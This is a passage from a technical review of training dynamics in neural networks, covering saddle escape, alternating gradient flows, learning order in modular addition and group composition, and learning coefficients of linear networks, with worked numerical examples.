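The results on critical points and invariant manifolds apply to deep networks, but the analysis of growth rates covers only two layers. For deeper nonlinear networks, most existing proofs are about the escape from the origin.

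Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, used the fact that the output of an $L$-layer ReLU network without biases scales with the $L$-th power of the overall size of its weights. If the initial weights are small enough, the vector of all weights first turns until it reaches an escape direction, along which the gradient changes only the vector's length, and then grows along that direction. Each escape direction has a speed, and the time the weights spend near the origin is inversely proportional to that speed.

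Their main theorem is that the weight matrices of the fastest escape direction are close to rank one in the deeper layers. In layer $\ell$, counted from the input, the ratio of the largest singular value to the second is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times a constant that depends on the data. Going 16 times deeper therefore doubles the guaranteed ratio. The ReLUs also have less effect in deeper layers, because nearly all their inputs are positive.

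The early layers can have higher rank. One example is a three-layer network trained on eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with labels alternating between $+1$ and $-1$. If every weight matrix must have rank one, the best escape speed is $\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$, because a neuron that responds to one point also responds to its two neighbours, whose opposite labels cancel part of the signal. With four first-layer neurons and a first weight matrix of rank two, the network can respond to just two points on opposite sides of the circle. These have the same label, so nothing cancels and the speed is 0.5. In experiments that followed the direction of the weights by gradient descent, wider networks were more likely to find this faster solution.

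The constant in the theorem is so large that, for these eight points, the bound would rule out nothing before about layer 115,000 if the best speed were still 0.5 in a much deeper network. Evidence for networks of ordinary depth comes from experiments. In a six-layer network trained on handwritten digits, one singular value dominated every layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second emerged toward the end of training.

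The circle example also shows that effective width, counted layer by layer, does not have to rise by one at the first drop. Bantzis and colleagues propose bottleneck rank as the quantity that grows in deep ReLU networks. This is the smallest $k$ for which the function can compress its input to $k$ numbers and then compute the output from those alone. The fastest escape has bottleneck rank one, and they conjecture that each later saddle has a higher bottleneck rank.

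### How long the first escape takes

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated the length of the first plateau for smooth activation functions such as tanh. They considered networks with one output in which the first $r$ layers start at size $\varepsilon$ and the remaining layers at ordinary size. With $\Gamma=\|\mathbb{E}[yx]\|$, the length of the vector of correlations between the target $y$ and the inputs, the escape time is proportional to

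$$\frac1\Gamma\ \ (r=1), \qquad \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\Gamma}\ \ (r=2), \qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma\,\varepsilon^{\,r-2}}\ \ (r\ge3).$$

These waiting times are the same as those of deep linear networks, but with the number of small layers in place of the total depth. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, the wait is 4.6 for two small layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four, regardless of the network's total depth.

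The proof relies on a balance between adjacent layers. In linear and ReLU networks, gradient flow exactly conserves the difference between the squared sizes of adjacent weight matrices. A smooth activation $\sigma$ breaks this balance by an amount that depends on $z\sigma'(z)-\sigma(z)$. For tanh, this expression is about $-\tfrac23z^3$, which is less than one millionth in magnitude at $z=0.01$, so the balance holds almost exactly until the network has left the saddle.

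Rawal and DeWeese tested the law by fixing the unknown constant with one measurement and then predicting the other escape times. The predictions closely matched simulated training on handwritten digits and small photographs, and they also held for stochastic gradient descent.

Skip connections carry a signal past one or more layers. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, four-layer networks learned faster when the connection bypassed more layers. A similar count of layers may explain this result, since the bypassed layers could stay near zero and a network that skipped two of them behaved much like a two-layer network.

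The law also predicts what a network with one output learns first. Even if the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, only their combined correlation with the inputs matters near the origin. The network learns the linear parts of all the features there in one step, as a single-output linear network does. Features that point in opposing directions partly cancel and delay the escape. Across 18 conditions, predictions based on $\Gamma$ were off by less than 1% on average, while three measures that ignored the angles between features were off by 38% to 49%. The law does not apply if $\Gamma$ is zero, as when the target is the product of two independent inputs with mean zero.

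Tanh networks are among those the theorem covers, so a well-understood first escape does not guarantee a staircase afterwards.

### After the first saddle

The results that follow training furthest past the origin are for homogeneous networks, whose output scales with a fixed power of the overall weight size. Kumar and Haupt proved that after leaving the origin, gradient flow comes close to a particular saddle. At this saddle, some neurons typically have zero incoming and outgoing weights. For linear units and activations such as the squared ReLU, but not the ordinary ReLU, they also proved that neurons inactive during the escape remain inactive up to the saddle.

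In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) proved that if the flow starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time, during which the weights of the inactive neurons remain small but settle into a direction. Near the saddle, the network's output is approximately the sum of what the active neurons compute and a term that is homogeneous in the small weights. The small weights then grow in whatever direction best matches the remaining error, as all the weights did near the origin.

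Their observations of deep networks near the origin also fit the division into sparse and low-rank growth. With squared or higher-power activations, typically one neuron per layer became active. With ReLU, several neurons per layer did, but the weight matrices usually had rank one.

We know what happens after the network leaves this saddle only from experiments. Kumar and Haupt saw gradient descent approach another saddle of the same kind while the inactive neurons stayed inactive. They based a training method, Neuron Pursuit, on this pattern. It starts with one neuron per layer, trains the network, adds a neuron with carefully chosen weights, and trains again. Its success in experiments supports the idea that networks can learn this way, but it does not prove that ordinary gradient descent does. For two-layer networks, the alternating algorithm of Kunin and colleagues predicts when each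 new unit becomes active, using a utility function that measures how well the unit matches the remaining error.

A proof of the full staircase for deep nonlinear networks faces several obstacles. Weights that are balanced and exactly rank one stay that way in a linear network, but in a deep ReLU network they are only approximately rank one and the balance between layers is weaker, so Bantzis and colleagues could not show that the low rank lasts until the second saddle. The argument of Rawal and DeWeese also can't simply be restarted at the escape, because by then the small layers have grown along one direction while other directions may still be tiny, and the nonlinear parts of the target, which played no role before, begin to matter.

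It is also unclear how close a trajectory must be to an invariant manifold to reach the next saddle before drifting away, and which saddle it will reach. In a linear task with ten modes, 252 functions of rank five correspond to critical points. With whitened inputs and small balanced weights, gradient flow approaches the one with the five strongest modes, but no general rule is known for correlated inputs. In diagonal networks, the current saddle alone does not determine the next one, and the same may be true of other networks.

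Zhang and colleagues do not know whether their list of critical points is complete. If it were, then at every plateau near a critical point, the network would be computing something a narrower network could. But particular data sets might create other critical points, and we could not infer the network's effective width from a plateau near one of those.

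## Alternating gradient flows in two-layer networks

A wide network can pause at the solution of a narrower one, but for most nonlinear networks we can't predict from that alone which unit will grow next, or when. Kunin and colleagues devised an algorithm, alternating gradient flows (AGF), that predicts both for two-layer networks with small initial weights. In AGF, unused neurons slowly change direction and grow during each plateau, and the neurons already in use quickly adjust to a newly active one during each drop in the loss.

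### Dormant and active neurons

The network computes $f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$, where the activation function $\sigma$ is zero at zero. The weights of neuron $i$ are $\theta_i=(w_i,a_i)$. The neuron is dormant if $\theta_i$ is close to zero, and so adds almost nothing to the output, and active if its weights have ordinary size. There are $2^H$ ways to divide $H$ neurons into these two groups. Each division has its own critical points, and alternating gradient flows (AGF) predicts which divisions training passes through.

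Neurons in a two-layer network influence one another only through the residual $r(x)=y(x)-f(x)$, the part of the target that the network has not yet fitted. Near a saddle the residual depends almost entirely on the active neurons, which have stopped moving. Each dormant neuron therefore evolves independently of the others, against a fixed residual. Its utility is the average product of its output and the residual,

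$$U_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(x)\cdot a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\bigr].$$

While the neuron is small, gradient flow on the loss moves its weights in the direction in which this utility rises fastest.

### Direction and size

Doubling all the weights of a linear or ReLU neuron multiplies its utility by 4, because input and output weights multiply each other. For a neuron that squares its input, the factor is 8. In general the utility near zero scales as some power $\kappa$ of the neuron's size, with $\kappa=2$ for linear and ReLU neurons and $\kappa=3$ for quadratic ones. Write $\rho$ for the size $\|\theta\|$ and $\bar\theta=\theta/\rho$ for the direction. Gradient flow then becomes

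$$\frac{d\bar\theta}{dt}=\rho^{\kappa-2}\,\nabla_{\!\perp}U(\bar\theta),\qquad \frac{d\rho}{dt}=\kappa\,\rho^{\kappa-1}\,U(\bar\theta),$$

where $\nabla_{\!\perp}U$ is the part of the gradient perpendicular to $\bar\theta$. Both equations come from the fact that the gradient at size $\rho$ is $\rho^{\kappa-1}$ times the gradient at size one. Its component along $\bar\theta$ changes the size, and Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions says that this component equals $\kappa U$. The perpendicular component turns the vector. A short vector turns through a larger angle than a long one for the same sideways movement, which removes one factor of $\rho$.

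At $\rho=0.01$ the direction thus changes about 100 times faster than the size. But the neuron also has to grow a hundredfold before it affects the output, so its direction settles well before then only if growing takes much longer than turning. This is the case for $\kappa=2$, where the time to turn does not depend on $\rho$ and the time to grow is proportional to $\ln(1/\rho)$. For $\kappa=3$, smaller initial weights slow both by the same factor, and a neuron can become active before its direction has settled. Kunin and colleagues showed that, as the initial weights vanish, alignment takes a negligible share of the plateau only when $\kappa=2$.

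The size equation can be integrated using the accumulated utility $S_i(t)=\int_0^t\kappa\,U_i(\bar\theta_i)\,dt'$. The result is

$$\rho(t)=\rho(0)\,e^{S(t)}\ \ (\kappa=2),\qquad \frac1{\rho(t)}=\frac1{\rho(0)}-S(t)\ \ (\kappa=3).$$

In AGF, a neuron counts as active once $\rho$ reaches 1. From a starting size of 0.01, this takes an accumulated utility of 4.6 if $\kappa=2$ and 99 if $\kappa=3$. The plateau ends when the first neuron reaches its threshold.

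### The algorithm

All neurons start dormant, and AGF repeats two steps:

1. Keep the active neurons fixed. Let the direction of each dormant neuron follow the gradient of its utility, and add up its utility over time, until one neuron reaches its threshold.
2. Make that neuron active. Run gradient flow on all the active neurons together until their loss reaches a local minimum, then compute the new residual.

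The second step is instantaneous on the time scale of the plateaus. Dormant neurons carry their directions and sizes over from one round to the next. The algorithm stops when no dormant neurons remain or the network is at a local minimum of the loss.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose a network with two ReLU neurons, A and B, has to map the inputs $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ to the targets 1.6, 1.2 and 0.9. Each neuron's output weight starts positive and equal to the norm of its input weights. A's input weights start positive for the first two examples and negative for the third, while B's start negative for the first and positive for the last two. A neuron outputs zero and receives no gradient on an example where its input weight is negative, so A can fit only the first two examples and B only the last two.

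In the first round the residual equals the targets. The best direction for A has input weights in the ratio 1.6 to 1.2. A neuron of size one has half of its squared weight in the output weight and half in the input weights, so A's utility in this direction is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\sqrt{1.6^2+1.2^2}=0.333$. B's utility in its best direction is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\sqrt{1.2^2+0.9^2}=0.25$. We measure both time and accumulated utility in units of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the initialization scale, so that the threshold is 1. Since $\kappa=2$, accumulated utility grows at twice these rates, and A becomes active at time $1/0.667=1.5$. By then B has accumulated 0.75. A then grows until it fits the first two examples exactly.

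In the second round, only the third example has a residual, and the utility of B falls to $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot0.9=0.15$. B needs another 0.25 at a rate of 0.3, which takes 0.83 units of time. It then fits the third example, and the algorithm stops.

| Rescaled time | Residual | Accumulated utility of A | Accumulated utility of B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | (1.6, 1.2, 0.9) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.802 |
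| 1.5 to 2.33 | (0, 0, 0.9) | active | 0.75 to 1 | 0.135 |
| after 2.33 | (0, 0, 0) | active | active | 0 |

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the two drops come at about 10 and 16 units of ordinary time. On its own, B would have become active at rescaled time 2, but neuron A delays it by fitting the example they share. Because B has already grown during the first plateau, it needs only 0.83 units of rescaled time after the first drop, compared with 3.33 from a fresh start.

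In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) proved this prediction for perpendicular inputs of unit length. They showed that gradient flow converges to such a jump process as the initial weights shrink to zero. One neuron activates at each jump and fits every remaining example it responds to. The result holds with high probability for $n$ examples if the number of neurons is at least of order $\log n$ and far below $2^{n/2}$. It assumes that once a neuron's response to an example reaches zero, it stays at zero, which matches what they observed in practice. In a simulation with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times they had calculated without training the network.

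### When an active neuron becomes dormant again

During the second step, gradient flow may carry an active neuron back toward zero. For activations such as ReLU and the square, gradient flow conserves $(\kappa-1)\|a\|^2-\|w\|^2$ for each neuron. A large value would keep the neuron away from the origin, but small initial weights make this value almost zero.

This happened in the diagonal network whose first coefficient switched off at $\tau=13.3$ and returned with the opposite sign at $\tau=46.7$. In AGF's terms, the first neuron became dormant with its two weights in the worst possible direction. Their product had the wrong sign, so the neuron's utility was negative, and exactly at that direction the gradient has no perpendicular component to turn the weights. The neuron therefore had to shrink before the product could change sign. Its accumulated utility fell from 1 to 0, reaching 0 at $\tau=30$,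 and climbed back to 1 after the sign change. Alignment is fast from almost every direction when $\kappa=2$, but training had put the weights close to an exception.

AGF still handles this case correctly because in diagonal networks it converges to the jump algorithm that describes gradient flow in the limit of small weights.

### Linear networks and linear attention

In fully connected linear networks, Kunin and colleagues tracked perpendicular directions, each with an input part and an output part, rather than individual neurons. They did this because mixing the hidden neurons with any invertible matrix, and undoing the mixture in the next layer, leaves the function unchanged. The dormant directions align with the singular modes of the part of the input-output correlation that the network has not yet fitted, and each direction's utility is half the corresponding singular value. If the modes'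 input directions are also principal directions of the inputs, a mode of strength $s$ activates at rescaled time $1/s$, as a coefficient of size $s$ does in a diagonal network with whitened inputs.

For other inputs, they conjectured a formula for the whole sequence of functions, losses and times. In simulations with Gaussian inputs of very unequal variances, the formula predicted the growth of the singular values well whether or not the directions matched. The conjecture remains unproven because the singular directions of the unfitted part change after each round. The dormant directions then have to turn again, and the one with the most accumulated utility may no longer be the one with the largest singular value.

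The formula also assumes that the active directions reach the best possible fit of their rank, which is not always true. In the earlier example, two modes have strengths 0.3 and 0.2 and input variances 1 and 0.25. Aligned weights learn the 0.3 mode first and pause at a loss of 0.08, but the best rank-one fit uses the other mode and has a loss of 0.045.

Linear attention is the first case with $\kappa=3$. The input contains $N$ examples of a linear regression problem plus one new input, and the model has to predict the output for the new one. If each attention head has rank one, it acts like a neuron in which three sets of weights multiply. The utility of a head is largest when its keys and queries point along the strongest principal component of the inputs that no active head uses yet, and it is then proportional to the square of that component's variance $v$. Each new head lowers the loss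 by

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{Nv^2}{V+(N+1)v},$$

where $V$ is the total variance. With ten examples and two components of variance 1 and 0.5, the loss falls from 0.75 to 0.35 and then to 0.17. It does not reach zero because the heads apply the same fixed scaling to every regression problem.

The loss levels follow from an exact calculation, but the formula for the activation times gives only a lower bound because it assumes that every head is already aligned when the plateau begins. Running the algorithm numerically gave activation times close to those in real training.

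### Modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face with $p$ hours. For example, if $p=20$, then $15+8=3$. Trained networks are known to solve it with waves of particular frequencies, and Kunin and colleagues used AGF to work out the order in which they appear.

They encode the number $a$ as a fixed list of $p$ numbers, $x$, shifted around by $a$ places. From the encodings $x_a$ and $x_b$, the network must produce the encoding of $a+b$. Each neuron computes

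$$\bigl(u\cdot x_a+v\cdot x_b\bigr)^2\,w,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are its input weights and $w$ its output weights. Expanding the square gives one term that depends only on $a$, one that depends only on $b$, and twice the product of the two parts. Only the product is correlated with the encoding of $a+b$.

The Fourier transform writes $x$ as a sum of waves. Let $\hat x[k]$ be the coefficient of frequency $k$, a complex number that records the wave's strength and its phase, meaning its horizontal shift. Assume that the entries of $x$ average zero. The utility is then a sum with a separate term for each frequency,

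$$U=\frac{2}{p^3}\sum_{k\neq0}|\hat x[k]|^3\,u_kv_kw_k\cos\delta_k,$$

where $u_k$, $v_k$ and $w_k$ are the magnitudes of frequency $k$ in the three weight vectors. The angle $\delta_k$ is the sum of the phases of $u$ and $v$ at that frequency minus the phases of $w$ and $x$. For a neuron of size one, $U$ is largest if $u$, $v$ and $w$ are all cosine waves at the frequency with the largest coefficient and their phases fit together. The maximum is proportional to the cube of that coefficient's magnitude.

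A single such neuron cannot perform addition, because its output still contains the two unwanted squares. Several neurons at the same frequency can cancel them by spreading out their phases, and six are enough. To keep the calculation manageable, Kunin and colleagues assume that a group of neurons activates at once, although the algorithm activates them one at a time. The group then learns its frequency perfectly and lowers the loss by $|\hat x[k]|^2/p$. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular, so the group does not disturb what earlier groups have learned. In the next round, the utility has the same form without the learned frequency, so the same argument applies.

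The experiment used $p=20$, 18 neurons and an encoding made of three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. By the formula, the loss should pause at 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31 before reaching zero. Gradient descent learned the three frequencies in decreasing order of their coefficients, and AGF, run numerically from the same initial weights, closely followed the measured curves. The explicit formula for the times is again only a lower bound.

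### When the initial weights decide the order

In proving this order, Kunin and colleagues state that the utility has no local maxima except at the strongest frequency. This is incorrect, because with three factors in each term, every frequency with a nonzero coefficient has one. Consider a neuron entirely at a frequency whose coefficient is half the largest, so that its utility is one eighth of the maximum. Moving 1% of the squared weight in each of $u$, $v$ and $w$ to the strongest frequency lowers the original frequency's term by 0.0019 of the maximum and raises the strongest frequency's term by only 0.0010. The total utility falls, so gradient flow will keep the neuron at its original frequency.

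A simplified calculation shows which frequency a neuron ends up with. Suppose the three sets of weights start equally large at frequency $k$, with size $z_k$ and matching phases. While the weights are small, $dz_k/dt=c_kz_k^2$, where $c_k$ is proportional to $|\hat x[k]|^3$. The weights stop being small after about $1/(c_kz_k(0))$ units of time, so the neuron ends up with the frequency that has the largest product $c_kz_k(0)$. If $|\hat x[k]|$ is half as large at one frequency as at another, the weights at that frequency must start more than eight times larger to grow first, which explains why the order in the experiment was so clear. If the values of $|\hat x[k]|$ are similar, the result depends on the random initial weights. Scaling down the initial weights does not make the result less random, because it lengthens the growth time at every frequency by the same factor.

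Research on modular addition most often uses one-hot encoding, which represents each number as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The Fourier coefficients of a one-hot input all have the same magnitude. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 512 ReLU neurons on one-hot inputs with $p=23$. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. For quadratic neurons, the researchers proved that the frequency that comes to dominate a neuron is the one that starts with the largest magnitude and the best-matched phases.

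The whole sequence is now known for a related model. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) studies units that multiply three or more sets of weights, and targets made of perpendicular pieces. Each pair of a unit and a piece has a waiting time, which depends on the strength of the piece and on the unit's random initial weights. Yarotsky and colleagues proved that, as the initial weights vanish, gradient flow learns pairs in order of waiting time, each at exactly its waiting time, and skips any pair whose unit or piece already belongs to a learned pair. With fewer units than pieces, the network may miss some of the strongest pieces.

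One-hot modular addition fits this theorem if the weights are complex numbers. All pieces then have equal strength, and the network learns them in a completely random order. When $p$ is large, this randomness averages out and the loss curve becomes predictable. The theory also predicts that the drops crowd together as $p$ grows. The time the loss takes to fall from 80% to 20% of its initial value, divided by the wait before the first drop, shrinks roughly as $1/\log p$. The loss on a large problem can therefore appear to drop only once, even if the network learns each frequency in a separate step.

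With real weights, which are harder to analyze, each pair of opposite frequencies forms a block that takes three units to fit. The best squared error falls from 4 to 3, then 1, then 0 as units are added. In a simulation with $p=5$, the loss followed these levels, and the steps of different frequencies were interleaved. Yarotsky and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general. If quadratic neurons behave similarly, the assumption that a whole group activates at once hides steps within each frequency.

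### Longer sequences and other groups

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the analysis from adding two numbers to combining $k$ elements of any finite group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle, and the order of the operations may matter. The counterparts of frequencies are irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices that multiply in the same way as the group's elements. AGF predicts that the network learns them one at a time, starting with the one for which

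$$\frac{\|\hat x[\rho]\|^{k+1}}{(C_\rho\,n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}$$

is largest. Here $\rho$ stands for a representation and no longer for a neuron's size, $n_\rho$ is the dimension of its matrices, and $\|\hat x[\rho]\|$ measures how strongly the encoding contains it. The constant $C_\rho$ is 1 if the representation is equivalent to its complex conjugate and 2 otherwise.

With one-hot inputs, all the numerators are equal, so the network learns representations with smaller matrices first. For the triangle, the utility of the one-dimensional representation is 1.4 times that of the two-dimensional one when $k=2$, and 4 times when $k=5$. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that the smaller ratio at $k=2$ explains why earlier experiments, which combined only two elements, had trouble detecting a preference for small representations.

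Long sequences need very wide two-layer networks. For addition modulo 20, the theory requires 60 neurons for two numbers and 960 for five. The analysis also gives each neuron its own learning rate, which is higher for smaller neurons. This cancels the factor $\rho^{\kappa-2}$ in the equation for a neuron's direction, so neurons align before they grow. Ordinary gradient flow does not guarantee this order for $\kappa\ge3$. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses ordinary gradient flow, but covers only two elements with one-hot inputs.

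### How far the algorithm reaches

There is no general proof that AGF and gradient flow agree as the initial weights approach zero. Existing proofs cover diagonal networks, linear networks under special conditions, ReLU networks with perpendicular inputs, and products of weights with perpendicular targets. In nearly all of these cases, learning one feature either doesn't affect the others or affects them in a way that is easy to calculate. The main exception is diagonal networks with correlated inputs.

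The derivation of AGF depends on the network having only two layers. In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's gradient depends on the residual and on the weights above and below it, so dormant neurons no longer evolve independently. Marchetti and colleagues found that a trained recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, also acquired representations one by one. They call extending AGF to such networks a major open problem. *Alternating Gradient Flow Utility* (2026) adapts the utility into a score for deciding which parts of a deep network to remove, but a useful score would not show that deep networks learn in the order AGF describes.

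The theory of alternating gradient flows is also limited for networks with ordinary initial weights. Kunin and colleagues note that loss curves in practice often have no visible steps. They suggest that a smooth curve may consist of many small transitions, which would be hard to check from the loss alone.

### What "simple" means here

AGF contains no penalty for complexity. Early in training, the network's computation is simple in the sense that few neurons are active, but the next neuron to activate is the one whose output correlates best with the remaining error over the plateau, adjusted for the neuron's starting size. The network therefore learns a complicated feature that correlates strongly with the error before a simple one that correlates weakly.

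In the ReLU example, a third neuron that responded to all three data points would have activated at time 1.37, before A, and fitted them all in a single drop in the loss. Without it, the network ends with two active neurons, although one could have fitted the data. The sum of its squared weights is 5.8, compared with 4.4 for the one-neuron solution. Town and colleagues proved that for networks of moderate width, this excess stays within a constant factor of the minimum. The solution is therefore fairly simple by that measure, though usually not the simplest.

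Comparing representations at equal total weight does introduce some preference for simplicity, because a representation with larger matrices has to spread that weight over more entries, which lowers its utility. This preference depends on weight size, unlike the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which measures the volume of good settings around a solution. In modular addition, the strongest frequency has both the highest utility and the largest effect on the loss. If all frequencies add equally to $\lambda$, the Bayesian account also predicts that the strongest one comes first, so we could not tell from that order which explanation is right.

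## Saddles as low-rank strata and how to measure their complexity

The Bayesian account ranks solutions by their loss and their learning coefficient $\lambda$. To compare this account with a training path, we need a value of $\lambda$ at each plateau, but plateaus are near saddles, where the usual definition fails. Linear networks are a good setting for developing a replacement definition, because all their saddles are known and $\lambda$ has an exact formula at the minima.

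The running example is now a network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, which has 18 weights. The inputs are whitened and the modes have strengths 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, as before.

### Critical points by rank and by mode

Write $M=W_2W_1$ for the map that a two-layer linear network computes. At a critical point both gradients are zero:

$$W_2^\top(\Sigma-M)=0,\qquad (\Sigma-M)W_1^\top=0.$$

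Multiplying the first equation by $W_1^\top$ on the left and the second by $W_2^\top$ on the right gives $M^\top(\Sigma-M)=0$ and $(\Sigma-M)M^\top=0$. The output directions of $M$ are therefore perpendicular to those of the remaining error $\Sigma-M$, and the same holds for the input directions, so the modes of $M$ and the error together make up the modes of $\Sigma$. If all strengths differ, the network has learned each mode either completely or not at all, which explains the eight kinds of critical point mentioned earlier.

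Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989, for two layers, that all of these critical points except the global minimum are saddles. Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, give a geometric proof for any number of layers, assuming only that no input coordinate is a linear combination of the others. They show that critical points of the layered network correspond to critical points of the loss on matrices $M$ of a fixed rank, so the layers can be ignored when classifying them. They also define a larger set that contains all the critical points, the critical thalweg, named after the line that connects the lowest points of a valley. It consists of every matrix $M$ whose loss cannot be lowered by first applying any linear transformation to the inputs. In their experiments, gradient descent quickly approached the thalweg but bypassed the saddles on it.

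Saddles also differ in how many downhill directions they have. Suppose the network has learned $k$ modes with balanced weights. Each pair of an unlearned mode of strength $s$ and an unused hidden direction has two weights, $x$ and $y$, which change the loss by about $-sxy$. The loss falls if $x$ and $y$ grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs, so each of the $(3-k)^2$ pairs has one downhill direction. Each pair of a learned mode $i$ and an unlearned mode $j$ also has a direction with curvature $s_i-s_j$, which is negative if the unlearned mode is stronger. The following table gives the resulting counts.

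| Modes learned | Rank | Loss | Downhill directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.07 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.025 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.065 | 6 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 2 | 0.045 | 3 |
| all | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The three saddles that gradient flow approaches from small balanced weights have 9, 4 and 1 downhill directions, the fewest of any saddle at each rank. As a mode grows, the curvature along its direction of growth changes from $-s$ to $2s$. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) reports matching behavior in a network with two units per layer trained by SGD. Each time the network learned a mode, one or more eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, changed from negative to positive.

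A saddle is strict if the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Two-layer linear networks have only strict saddles. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* proves this for the saddles that training approaches as the initial weights shrink to zero. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz classified the saddles of deeper linear networks and found that many are not strict. The simplest example is the origin of a three-layer network, where all second derivatives of the loss are zero.

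If the inputs are not whitened, a mode's strength in this classification is $s/\sqrt v$, where $v$ is the average square of the input along the mode's direction. Early growth still depends on $s$, not $s/\sqrt v$, so training can pause at a rank-one saddle that is not the best rank-one solution, as in the earlier example with unequal input variances.

### Sorting all the weights into strata

Critical points make up a small part of parameter space. In *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) sort all settings of a linear network's weights into strata. Two settings belong to the same stratum if changing the coordinates of the inputs, hidden layers and outputs turns one into the other. There are finitely many strata for any depth and widths.

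The ranks of $W_1$, $W_2$ and their product identify each stratum of a two-layer network. The running example has 20 strata. The product has rank zero in ten of them, rank one in six, rank two in three, and rank three in one. The product can have rank zero even when the weights are nonzero, because $W_1$ can send every input into hidden directions that $W_2$ maps to zero. At a critical point, however, the equations above imply that all three ranks are equal, so only four of the 20 strata contain critical points.

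The strata also make it possible to calculate $\lambda$ by hand. Suppose the target is the zero map, so a perfect fit means $W_2W_1=0$. Matrices $W_1$ of rank $a$ form a set of dimension $a(6-a)$. For each of them, $W_2$ must vanish on $a$ hidden directions, which leaves it $3(3-a)$ free dimensions. These two dimensions add up to 9, 11, 11 and 9 for $a=0,1,2,3$. The set of exact fits therefore has dimension 11 in an 18-dimensional parameter space, so its codimension is 7. In any model with a real-analytic loss, $\lambda$ is at most half the codimension. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved, using Aoyagi's formula, that it is exactly half for linear networks, so here $\lambda=3.5$. They call these networks "mildly singular" for this reason.

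### Two sequences of learning coefficients

Aoyagi and Watanabe found the learning coefficients of two-layer linear networks in 2005, and Aoyagi later extended the result to any depth. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates the general formula. For two layers in which the inputs, hidden units and outputs all number $d$, and a target of rank $r$, it reduces to

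$$\lambda=\frac{r(2d-r)}{2}+\frac{3q^2+\delta}{8},\qquad q=d-r,$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if $q$ is odd and 0 if it is even. The first term is half the dimension of the set of rank-$r$ matrices, so it is the cost of specifying the map. The second is the cost of the $q$ hidden units that the target does not need. With finite data these units fit some of the noise.

If the network has only as many hidden units as the target's rank, the second term disappears. Two sequences follow for the running example.

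| $k$ | $\lambda$ of a network with $k$ hidden units | $\lambda$ of the three-unit network when the target has rank $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The column for $k$ hidden units describes models of different sizes. Aoyagi's formula assumes that the network can represent the target, but the same values hold if the target has more modes and the narrow network learns the strongest $k$. In the one-unit network, for example, five of the six weight directions raise the loss and the sixth only rescales one layer against the other, which gives $\lambda=5/2$. These are the values to use for deciding how many hidden units a dataset supports.

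In the column for the three-unit network, the model stays fixed and the source of the data changes. This shows the penalty for using a network that may be larger than necessary. Watanabe's theory also implies that the average generalization error of Bayesian prediction is about $\lambda/n$, as Levine explains. This error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one. With a rank-one target and 1,000 examples, the error is about 0.0025 for the one-unit network and 0.004 for the three-unit network. It would be 0.009 for a model with 18 weights and a bowl-shaped minimum, so the unused units add some error, but less than their number of weights would suggest.

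The steps in complexity are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 in one column and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in the other, so the two columns would give different critical sample sizes. Every number in the table is a coefficient at a minimum, but describing a plateau requires the coefficient at a saddle, where a three-unit network has learned $k$ modes of a rank-three target.

### Why the definition fails at a saddle

Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient at a point $w^*$ inside a ball where no setting of the weights has lower loss than $w^*$. A saddle has no such ball. Lejay and colleagues show that in the two-weight network with $s=1$, the loss is below its value at the origin wherever the product of the weights is between 0 and 2. These settings fill half of any small square around the origin, whatever the tolerance, so the exponent would be zero.

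The free energy has the same problem. On a ball around a saddle, the integral of $e^{-nL}$ comes mostly from the parameters with the lowest loss, which are at the edge of the ball. For large $n$, the ball's free energy therefore depends on its radius and gives little information about the saddle at its center.

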